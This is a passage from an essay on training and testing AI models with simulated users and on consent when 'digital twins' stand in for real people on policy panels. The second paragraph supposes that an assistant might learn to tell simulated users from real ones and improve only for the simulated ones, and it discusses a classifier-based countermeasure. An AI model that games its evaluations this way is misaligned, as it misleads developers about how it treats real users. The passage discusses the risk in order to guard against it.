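Pairing an assistant with a simulated user it wasn't trained with is an easy but partial test of its training. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with a role-playing user and another with a fine-tuned user. The first scored 88.5 with the role-playing user but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The second scored 82.5 with the fine-tuned user and 88.7 with the role-playing one, which it hadn't trained with. A low score with an unfamiliar simulator is a useful warning, but a high score is less reassuring because all the simulators may share a fault, such as being too agreeable.

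An assistant might also learn to tell simulated users from real ones and improve only for the simulated ones. Kang and colleagues suggest training simulated users until a classifier that reads the assistant's internal state can't tell them apart from people. That would keep the assistant from recognizing simulated users, but they could still be wrong about what people want in ways the classifier misses. Developers would still need to test the final assistant on people who took no part in its training.

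### Consent to being represented

The people in the British discussions gave informed consent to a study and were paid. Agreeing to let researchers learn from one's comments is different from agreeing to let a model speak in one's place. People can question an elected representative in public and vote her out, even if they never chose her, but someone whose twin a company uses on a private panel may not know that the twin exists.

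As simulation improves, it depends less on the person's cooperation. Someone who reviews a drug probably doesn't expect a program to infer her views on health policy from her review. Gwern's model of Congress could start from speeches and voting records, and he sees the ability to emulate other people as a strength of his proposal. A twin may also state an opinion that the person it simulates has kept private. This is worse when the twin is accurate, because people have more reason to believe it.

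A strict rule would allow a twin only if the person had agreed to this use, could see what it said and could withdraw it. But such a rule could skew the results. If 80% of the yes voters on sick notes agreed to have twins but only 40% of the no voters did, even perfect twins would vote 48 to 16, or 75% yes instead of 60%. Similarly, people who refused twins because they distrust AI would be missing from decisions about AI. The correction with real answers can fix this if the official also samples people who refused a twin and enough of them are willing to answer a human.

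Consent matters less when a panel of twins isn't making the decisions. A developer with 1,000 possible rules for an assistant could use twins to find the 20 that seem most divisive, then put those 20 to real people. The twins' mistakes would mostly waste some of the participants' time. Jarrett and colleagues similarly suggest testing decision procedures on simulated representatives before real groups use them.

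A panel that defaults to yes will miss some conflicts and show agreement where the twins have the least information. So the developer should also pick some questions at random from those the twins agree on. Real participants should be able to add their own questions, because a rule that troubles people may not be among the 1,000.
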